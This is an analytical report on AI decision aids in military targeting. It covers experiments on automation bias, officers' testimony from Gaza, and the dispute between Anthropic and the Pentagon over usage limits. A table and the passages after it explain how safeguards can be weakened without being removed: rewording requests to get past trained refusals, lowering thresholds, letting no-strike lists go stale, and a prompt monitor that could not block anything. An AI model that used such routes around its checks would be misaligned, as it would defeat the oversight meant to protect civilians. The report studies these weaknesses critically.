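Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice despite evidence that should raise doubt. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. For example, an officer might approve a strike on a bakery because the software labels it a depot. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An officer might never ask about a school because the software did not flag it.

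Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from a machine that one would accept from a person, can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, count this as a case of algorithm aversion because, in their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

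To show automation bias, a researcher has to find that people given wrong advice, along with evidence against it, make more mistakes than they would have made without the advice. To show algorithm aversion, the researcher gives two groups the same advice, tells one that it came from software and the other that it came from an analyst, and finds that the first group accepts it less often.

People can be averse to an algorithm and still approve most of its errors. Suppose officers approve 90 of 100 bad targets when an analyst proposes them, but 80 of 100 when software does. A finding of aversion is therefore weak evidence that the human check works.

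Many legal scholars expect automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite scholars who warn that these aids could turn officers into passive recipients of the software's output, among them Dorsey and Bo (2025) in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. Civilian research offers some support for this concern. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues also cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers may therefore check a more reliable aid less carefully.

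### Israeli personnel and a replica of a real aid

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports the largest experiment on soldiers, which found the opposite of what the lawyers expected. Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision aid used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to their University of Haifa project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (2025), officers might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because they worry about the software's limits and about who answers for its errors.

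Participants assessed targets in simulated strikes using intelligence from either the software or human analysts. They were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from analysts, and the gap was widest when expected civilian harm was high. Shereshevsky reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The second experiment added explanations. Participants saw three pieces of source data behind each recommendation, according to a reader's comment under Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study. Shereshevsky says more detailed information eliminated the gap between software and analysts, whereas the abstract reports only that explanation reduced the aversion. It also reports that explanation led people to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully.

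Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of these effects. If officers review 1,000 recommendations, a gap of two percentage points means they reject 20 strikes that they would have approved on an analyst's word, and a gap of 20 points means they reject 200.

It is also unclear whether explaining a recommendation protects civilians. An officer who sees the source data may notice that a phone belongs to the target's brother, or may find a wrong recommendation more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely. A useful test would measure whether explanations lower approval of wrong targets without changing approval of correct ones. Israeli officers may have had little explanation to read. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* noted that Gospel reportedly gave no reasons for the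 targets it selected. The paper expected commanders to want several human sources to cross-check those targets.

The same commenter reported that people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary were more likely to approve of strikes, as were men and conservatives. This is a correlation between people, so it does not prove that a given officer approves strikes more readily when angry. But it suggests how a vengeful national mood could weaken the human check without any change in orders, especially in an army that has just called up its reservists.

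### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested automation bias more directly. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from an earlier survey in nine countries. To make the groups comparable, they kept only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave a first answer, received advice, and could then change their minds. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the source had either been tested extensively or was still being tested. Half of the advice was wrong. In some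 rounds, participants received no advice.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer after advice from AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed their answer after advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
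| Changed their answer when the source was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the source was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

*Results from Kahn and colleagues. The first three rows cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.*

The second row is the best measure of automation bias. The first row understates it because its total includes trials in which the advice was right. The second comes from a statistical model that includes only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. On that measure, cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

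The figures for aversion are harder to interpret. If half of the advice was correct, the 44 per cent of all trials counted as aversion would be nearly nine in ten of the trials with correct advice, which seems too many to attribute to distrust. Kahn and colleagues accept that some people may have been confident in their first answer, and the count may also include people who had agreed with the aid from the start. Cadets also changed their answers almost as often for the algorithm as for the analyst, so they were reluctant to take advice from either and showed little aversion to algorithms in particular.

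Cadets paid more attention to whether the source was well tested, and changed their answers almost twice as often when it was. Kahn and colleagues treat this as good calibration, and outside a laboratory it would be sensible. In the experiment, though, the well-tested source was wrong as often as the other one, so the label the cadets trusted carried no information. A government in a hurry can create the same situation by waiving the difficult tests and still calling an aid tested. Something similar may have happened in Gaza, where the Israeli army kept relying on one early test of Lavender after officers had changed the threshold.

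There are several reasons not to read too much into the gap between cadets and civilians. The cadets got 77 per cent of practice answers right, against 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but it cannot adjust for every reason a cadet might take the exercise seriously. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were volunteers who got a little course credit, and none had yet served as an officer. The study also measured only errors of commission.

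Both groups could at least look at the aircraft, and advice may matter less when people can see for themselves. The Australian Army Research Centre reported experiments in which AI-generated inputs made no detectable difference to decisions, apparently because participants trusted their own senses. An intelligence officer with a name, a score and a recording has much less to check the advice against.

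### What officers describe

The accounts from Gaza differ sharply from these experiments. Lavender's users described checks of about 20 seconds. *'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) introduces a documentary of the same name, which is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, mostly intelligence officers, who spoke anonymously. Some of the testimony had already appeared in +972 Magazine, so only part of it is new evidence.

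One officer said he knew of hundreds of cases in which families were going about their lives, with a television on or a baby crying, and then gave clearance to bomb them. Asked why, he replied, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." By his own account he had the contrary evidence, understood it and approved the strikes anyway, so this was not automation bias. Better software or training in its limits would not have changed his decision.

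The army disputes this account. A military official told i24NEWS (*IDF*, 2026) that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees all worked in the first, where analysts gather intelligence. The later stages include the approvals by an intelligence officer and a commander that the army had already described, as well as weapon planning, legal review, a last check just before the strike and a review afterwards. An analyst who remembers a high casualty estimate may not know that planners later chose a smaller weapon or that the neighbours had left.

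The official is right that an analyst cannot vouch for what happened later. But the military made these criticisms without seeing the whole film, and an officer who gave clearance to bomb was doing more than gathering intelligence. The seven stages are also not seven independent checks. If two officers each catch half of the errors by different means, a quarter get through. If the second relies on the first officer's file, half may get through, even if more officers sign off afterwards. At Minab, American staff at several stages worked from the same outdated entry.

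### Why the experiments and the testimony differ

Nationality can't explain the difference, because the participants in *Black Box Warfare* and the witnesses came from the same army.

The witnesses may not have been typical. Kahn and colleagues take this view in a footnote. They think early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders were prepared to accept. The Times investigation also found that the check varied between units. If most units checked properly, the experiment and the testimony could both be accurate about different people. But even under Kahn and colleagues' explanation, commanders accepted a high level of risk. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, told reporters that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a senior militant (NZ Herald). That standard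 had therefore changed, regardless of what officers thought of the software.

The conditions also differed. Participants in an experiment make a few decisions, have no quota, and know that researchers will examine their answers. An officer in October 2023 had a long list, little sleep, dead friends, and superiors who wanted more targets. In The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, the Israeli army acknowledged that people make more mistakes when they have less time. Its example was the rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani in June 2024, when the rescuers' vehicle got stuck and the army had minutes to save them. The hurry there came from a real emergency, but officers with a quota may have to hurry even when there is no emergency.

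Orders may matter more than either, because an officer's distrust of software can stop a strike only if the officer is allowed to act on it. Suppose an analyst doubts Lavender but is ordered to confirm only that the target is a man. The analyst hears a man's voice and passes the name on. The same analyst would show algorithm aversion in an experiment that allowed refusal. Kahn and colleagues concede that procedures could tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and they would blame senior officers for the result. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, concludes that a military's operating procedures ultimately determine what its AI systems do.

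This would also explain the sharpest conflict between the two kinds of evidence. Participants in *Black Box Warfare* were most wary of the software when a strike would kill many civilians, whereas the witnesses described routine approval of such strikes. The participants had to decide for themselves how much harm was acceptable, while the order of 7 October had largely settled that question for officers in Gaza.

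Orders are the most convincing of these explanations because they can account for both careful answers in an experiment and careless checks in a war without assuming that anyone lied. But the evidence for such orders comes mainly from the same anonymous witnesses. Fatigue and quotas probably contributed too, and nothing published separates their effects.

The experiments also begin after the software has selected the options a person will consider. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a commander whose screen highlights a single building while the aircraft run short of fuel. A sceptical officer might correctly reject that building and still never learn about a better target the software left out.

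### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied political or command pressure, so they don't show whether such pressure weakens the check. An army could test this in a training exercise. Staff would review several hundred recommendations over a few days, some deliberately wrong, with enough evidence in the file to find the errors. The organisers would randomly assign teams to conditions. Some teams would have no output target. Others would hear that their commander expected 100 approvals a day, or would watch a minister promise that number on television. Another group would learn that parliament was investigating civilian deaths. Half the teams in each condition would believe that the recommendations came from software, and half that they came from analysts.

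The organisers should also vary the time available, because a rushed officer and a tolerant one can both approve bad targets. Their results would look different:

| Invented result | Sound targets approved | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure, enough time | 80% | 20% |
| Quota, enough time | 95% | 48% |
| No quota, too little time | 65% | 35% |

Psychologists separate the two effects with a measure called d′ (d-prime), which shows how well people tell sound targets from wrong ones. It equals z(share of sound targets approved) − z(share of wrong targets approved), where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. In the first two rows d′ is about 1.7, so the officers with a quota can tell the targets apart as well as before but have lowered their standard for approval, which is a change in risk tolerance. In the last row d′ falls to about 0.8, because those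 officers have kept the same standard but are worse at telling the targets apart. If the minister's promise had the same effect as the commander's demand, that would be direct evidence that domestic politics can influence the person doing the check.

The closest existing study, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026), varied oversight. Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 using a conjoint experiment, which shows people invented cases with randomly varied features to find out how much each feature matters. Officers trusted AI more in strategic decisions when its use was non-lethal, it was precise, a person kept some control, and there was outside regulation, especially by international bodies. Those who favoured requiring Congress's approval for AI also trusted it more. So the political setting affects what senior officers think of AI.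 But the study varied restraints on AI, not demands for results, and it measured trust, which may not predict what an officer would do with a superior waiting for an answer.

Other work varies the AI's role. The VCU Wilder School describes two crisis simulations in which Christopher Whyte gave military and policy professionals no AI, AI as an aid, or AI with authority to decide. That design could show how AI changes a crisis, but each group would also need a version with political pressure, such as an impatient minister, to show how politics changes the use of AI.

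Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments to test the effect of procedures that demand too much trust in AI. Teams would make the test more realistic, because an officer in a targeting room has to reject a target in front of the people who asked for more targets, while a survey lets the officer do so in private.

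## Whether safeguards in software and contracts survive

If orders can make an officer's check meaningless, one answer is to set limits that officers cannot easily change. Some are technical safeguards built into software, data or testing. Suppliers can add others by training a model to refuse certain requests or by writing usage terms into a contract. How well a safeguard resists political pressure depends partly on who can change it and who would notice the change.

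### Who can change each safeguard

| Safeguard | Who can change it | Who would notice | How to weaken it without removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable settings, such as a threshold | An officer or engineer on duty | Few people outside the unit | Change the number |
| No-strike lists and checks on the age of data | Database staff, and commanders who may override a warning | Other users of the database | Stop updating the list, or click past the warnings |
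| Logs | Whoever runs the system | Investigators, if they ask | Record less, delete sooner, or never read them |
| Testing before fielding | Senior officials | Test staff, auditors and sometimes legislators | Set easier tests, or reuse an old result |
| Trained refusals | The supplier | Users, as soon as the model answers differently | Ask for a more permissive version, or reword the request |
| Usage terms | The supplier and the buyer together | Both parties, and the public if they quarrel | Add exceptions or vague wording |

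A threshold such as Lavender's is the easiest of these safeguards to weaken, because the software runs just as well with the threshold set at any value. An army could make the threshold harder to change by fixing a minimum in the code or by requiring someone outside the unit to approve each change.

Software compares a proposed target's coordinates with those of protected sites on a no-strike list and flags any overlap. The list can become less effective even if nobody deletes an entry. Suppose the number of schools, clinics and mosques in a country grows by 3 per cent a year and staff stop adding new ones. After seven years the list lacks about 19 per cent of the protected sites, but the software still shows that it has made the check.

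A check on the age of data can either warn the user or lock the target. Users can proceed despite a warning, as senior officers reportedly did before the strike on Minab. A lock keeps the target on hold until someone verifies it again or a named superior signs an exception.

A useful log records each recommendation, its score, the threshold in force, and how long a person took to approve it. Engineers can make tampering detectable by giving each entry a code, hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), where H turns any input into a short fingerprint. Altering an old entry changes every later code, so anyone with a copy of the latest code can detect the change. The codes don't help if the log leaves out the threshold or nobody reads it. Time stamps could show whether Israeli officers spent 20 seconds on each name, but the army has published none. Records can also go missing for years, as the Dutch footage of Hawija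 did.

Testing is harder to change quietly because more people take part in it. Before the Pentagon used a new version of Anthropic's model Claude, the department and its cloud providers tested it on prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with people's, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. But officials can lower a test's pass mark, or keep citing its result after the system has changed. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models leaves less time for testing, and cuts to the Pentagon's test office leave fewer people to do it.

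A trained refusal is part of the model. Users cannot remove it by arguing with the model, but a large customer can ask the supplier for a different version. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the judges noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, ran into refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic then worked with its partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work.

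Refusals are also a poor way to control military use, because a request usually doesn't show what it is for. A request to classify the vehicles in a photograph looks much the same whether the user is planning a strike or counting traffic. Suppliers therefore rely on usage terms to limit the purposes a model is used for, and these terms work only if the buyer obeys them or the supplier can detect a breach.

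### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. Anthropic let Claude Gov analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger. It granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

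Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded that the company permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who also runs Hegseth's waiver board. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to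 another supplier.

Michael did not want a supplier to have a say in operations. He told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

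Neither prohibition covered decision aids. Maven used Claude to sort and analyse intelligence, and Anthropic's terms allowed this as long as a person decided on each strike. The terms did not set an error rate, a threshold or a minimum time for the human check, so the school in Minab would have been no safer if the Pentagon had accepted all of them.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to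 reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" on social media, and Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The government then took these measures:

- Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out at the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it.
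- Hegseth barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.
- Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth's February statement was more clearly populist than his January strategy, in which he attacked an obstructive elite without claiming to speak for the people. In February he did both, writing that "the American people" and their commander-in-chief would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

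Michael dated his four-page risk memo 2 March, one business day after Hegseth posted the announcement. Pentagon rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while negotiating the contract. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei new draft terms and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to sue twice because the two laws send cases to different courts. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges' comparison: a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI "during an active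 military conflict". The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct the law covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | The same kinds of sabotage, and any other way to "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Does Anthropic fit? | No, it openly insisted on contract terms | Yes, whatever its motives |
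| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The government first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Lin found undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not. A deployed model does not change, Anthropic has no access to it, and an update means training a new model that the Pentagon can test before use. The government's lawyers then argued more narrowly that the company might deliver a "poisoned" new version. Lin saw no more reason to expect this from Anthropic than from any other supplier.

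The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the concern about new versions of Claude. The Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", Judge Gregory Katsas wrote, and Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. He added that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the rulings conflict less on the law than their results suggest, but they do conflict on whether Anthropic's public criticism caused its punishment.

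Under the ruling, a trained refusal may count as evidence against the company that built it. Judge Karen Henderson argued in her dissent that "manipulate" should cover only deliberate deception, because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records describe a different kind of threat.

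On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

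Even a complete victory would not put Claude back on military networks. Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, so it can avoid one supplier's limits by switching to another.

### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. It published extracts from the agreement, which allows the model to be used for all lawful purposes but bars it from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would keep its own safety software running and involve its own cleared staff. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to employees that later leaked.

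That judgement came from an angry competitor, but the wording has a weakness. A limit that applies only where Pentagon policy requires human control will shrink if the Pentagon loosens that policy. Anthropic's version would have stayed the same until both sides agreed to change it. OpenAI could reply that it kept some influence over how the military uses AI, while Anthropic lost all of its influence.

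Less is public about the other contracts. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had "never raised" such concerns, and his January strategy requires "any lawful use" language in all of these contracts. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

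Removing Claude took longer than the Pentagon had planned. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September officials expected to move all classified work off Claude by October. The original target was the end of August, but Claude was built into several systems, including Maven. According to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using it. American forces therefore fought the opening months of the war in Iran while depending on a supplier that their secretary had declared a risk to national security. Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency was deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in April.

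### Should the supplier or the government set the limits?

The best argument for the government is that voters can hold a president accountable for a war, but not a chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. case, said in a statement that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Michael's account of the real-time phone call illustrates a practical difficulty, since a commander cannot plan around a permission that may not come. A military with eight suppliers could also face eight sets of rules. People who like Anthropic's limits might object if another supplier forbade the use of its model to defend a particular ally.

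The argument for the supplier rests on its knowledge of the model. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from understanding "how these particular models behave", including how they fail. An aircraft manufacturer can state a maximum load without claiming authority over the air force. A supplier that knows its model will misidentify people has a duty to say so, and a contract term is a stronger warning than a footnote in a manual. An open refusal also leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. The Pentagon's risk assessor was also its negotiator, so the supplier may have been the only party with both the knowledge and a reason to object.

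The argument from knowledge supports Anthropic's prohibition on autonomous weapons much better than its prohibition on mass surveillance. Whether Claude can reliably run an autonomous weapon is a technical question, so if the Pentagon ran good tests and Claude passed, reliability would no longer be a reason for the prohibition. Mass surveillance is mostly a moral and legal question, and Amodei worries partly because Claude might do it very well. Anthropic also told the court that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so better test results might not have changed its mind.

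Secrecy weakens the government's argument. Democratic accountability requires voters to know what their leaders have chosen, but most of these contracts are secret. Americans learned that the Pentagon wanted to remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons largely because a supplier publicly refused.

Whether safeguards survive also depends heavily on how easily each side can leave the contract. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit the government could simply not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs. This is a good answer when there are several comparable suppliers. Until May 2026, however, the Pentagon had approved only one supplier of advanced models for its classified networks, which made a refusal by that supplier much closer to the veto that Hegseth complained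 of. The remedy was to approve more suppliers, as the Pentagon then did, and this did not require barring defence contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had more success enforcing its terms, at least on its own servers. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing a huge collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, much of it in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said officers had used the calls to prepare air strikes in Gaza. In May, Microsoft had said that a review found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. For months, some Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's work for Israel.

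Microsoft commissioned a new review by an outside law firm. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said the company had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. The records supported parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Anthropic could not have done the same with Claude Gov, because it could not see how the Pentagon was using the model. A supplier that runs the servers can at least measure how much a customer stores and which services it uses.

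The restriction probably did little to stop the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, well before Microsoft acted, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the army confirmed this. An Israeli official said the restriction would not damage the army's capabilities, and Microsoft's other work for the ministry continued.

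Israel had already protected itself against this kind of refusal in another contract. In October 2025 The Guardian reported that Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon, known as Project Nimbus, forbids the companies from suspending Israel's access even if it breaks their usual terms. A buyer that expects a supplier to object can negotiate this protection in advance, when few people are paying attention.

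### Does it help to make removal difficult?

A safeguard may survive only if removing it is slow, public or has consequences for those responsible. The cases of quick, quiet removal fit this well. Israeli officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold without any public decision, and the army dropped its daily cap on endangered civilians after two days. American officers reportedly clicked past the warnings about old data. In each case, the change was quick, had almost no consequences for those who made it, and became public only because insiders spoke to journalists months later.

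But some limits have lasted without any of these protections. For about two years the Pentagon could have broken Anthropic's terms without the company finding out, and there is no public evidence that it did. Instead it asked for permission, then fought the refusal in court. This is a weak counterexample, since the Pentagon may not have wanted to use Claude in those ways yet, and some officials may have feared a leak. Israel's limit on civilian harm is a better counterexample, although it is an order rather than software. Commanders tightened it in November 2023, even though it was secret and most Israeli voters would have been happy to leave it loose. American pressure may have been one reason.

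Whether publicity protects a safeguard depends on who is watching and what they want. Anthropic's terms were removed even though removing them took more than seven months, disrupted several military systems, and led to two lawsuits and worldwide publicity. The publicity may even have encouraged the government, since Lin concluded that it wanted to make a public example of the company. A leader who gains support by defeating an elite has a reason to remove a safeguard as publicly as possible. Publicity had the opposite effect on Microsoft, many of whose employees and customers objected to the surveillance.

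Pressure can also make a safeguard more expensive to keep. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts. Another supplier can read those figures and decide never to ask for limits.

The known cases are also a biased sample. A threshold does not make news if officers left it alone under pressure, or if they lowered it and nobody told a journalist. The known cases are too few and too unusual to show how often unreported safeguards survive.

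Delay at least gives others time to act. Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, while Claude was still in use on military networks. But an officer can lower a threshold in a minute and strike the extra targets the same night, long before a court or legislature could learn of the change.

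## Which institutions have held

An officer who lowers a decision aid's threshold may still have to deal with others, such as a lawyer in the same headquarters, a test director in the capital, a parliamentary committee that funds the software, or a judge years later. Politicians who want faster results therefore have a reason to weaken their oversight as well as the software.

An institution has held if it passes three tests:

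- It still exists.
- It still has enough staff to do its work, and they can see the targets, test data or contracts they have to check.
- It has stopped or changed something that a person in power wanted.

Effect is the hardest of these to observe. When a lawyer talks a commander out of a strike, there is usually no public record of it, and officers may never propose a strike they expect the lawyer to reject. The lack of a known refusal is therefore weak evidence that an institution failed. It is stronger evidence if superiors overruled an objection, though such cases also tend to stay secret.

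### The American civilian harm programme

In January 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian deaths. The order came five months after the drone strike in Kabul and shortly after The New York Times published a long investigation of deaths in the air war on Islamic State. Austin released the plan that August. It called for well over a hundred specialists, most of them in the regional commands, to advise on targets, study how civilians lived nearby and examine deaths afterwards. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would train them and collect lessons. Congress wrote the center into law in December 2022.

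The Pentagon began to dismantle the programme in early 2025, after Pete Hegseth became defence secretary. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90 per cent of the work had gone by the time of the war on Iran, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The centre survived because the law requires the defence secretary to operate it.

The same law does not set a minimum number of staff, so a secretary can comply while leaving the office nearly empty. The posts in the regional commands had even less protection, because they depended on Austin's plan and a 2023 Pentagon instruction, both of which any later secretary can rewrite. Congress preserved a legal duty that its members can cite and an office that a future secretary could refill without a new law.

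Hegseth's supporters can argue that little was lost. The laws of war already make commanders responsible for protecting civilians, and nobody had shown that the programme reduced deaths in its two and a half years. Its specialists could also only advise, not stop a strike. A full team at Central Command might have asked for a recent image of the school in Minab, but officers who reportedly clicked past the database's warnings could have ignored an adviser too. Still, an adviser can explain what is wrong with a particular target, which a warning about a file's age cannot do.

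### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because many members did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The director needs the Senate's approval, reports to the defense secretary rather than to the officials who buy weapons, and sends Congress an annual report. By law, a major weapons programme may not go beyond low-rate production until the director has reported on realistic tests.

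This rule delayed approval of full production of the F-35 fighter from 2019, when the Pentagon had planned it, to March 2024, because a simulator needed for the final tests was not ready. The office had resisted pressure from the Pentagon's largest weapons programme. But the manufacturer had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft by the time of the approval, under what was officially low-rate production, so the rule had much less effect on deliveries than on the decision.

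In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support, which he said would save more than $300 million a year. Several officials told CNN that the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile shield, had influenced the decision. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

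The statute preserved the director's post, the annual report and the rule on production, which Hegseth's waiver board cannot waive, but it did not protect the jobs of the people who do the tests. With half the staff, each programme gets about half the attention, even if the office takes on no new work.

The production rule also suits aircraft better than decision aids, because software has no production line and a supplier can send a new version to every user overnight. An equivalent rule for software would forbid a new version from proposing targets in operations until the director had reported its error rate. No American law contains such a rule, so the office has little power to block the systems that now change fastest.

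### Military lawyers in the United States

In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he was seeking a new one for the Navy. He told Fox News he did not want lawyers who act as "roadblocks". That September the Pentagon authorised up to 600 military lawyers to work temporarily as immigration judges, which left fewer to advise commanders.

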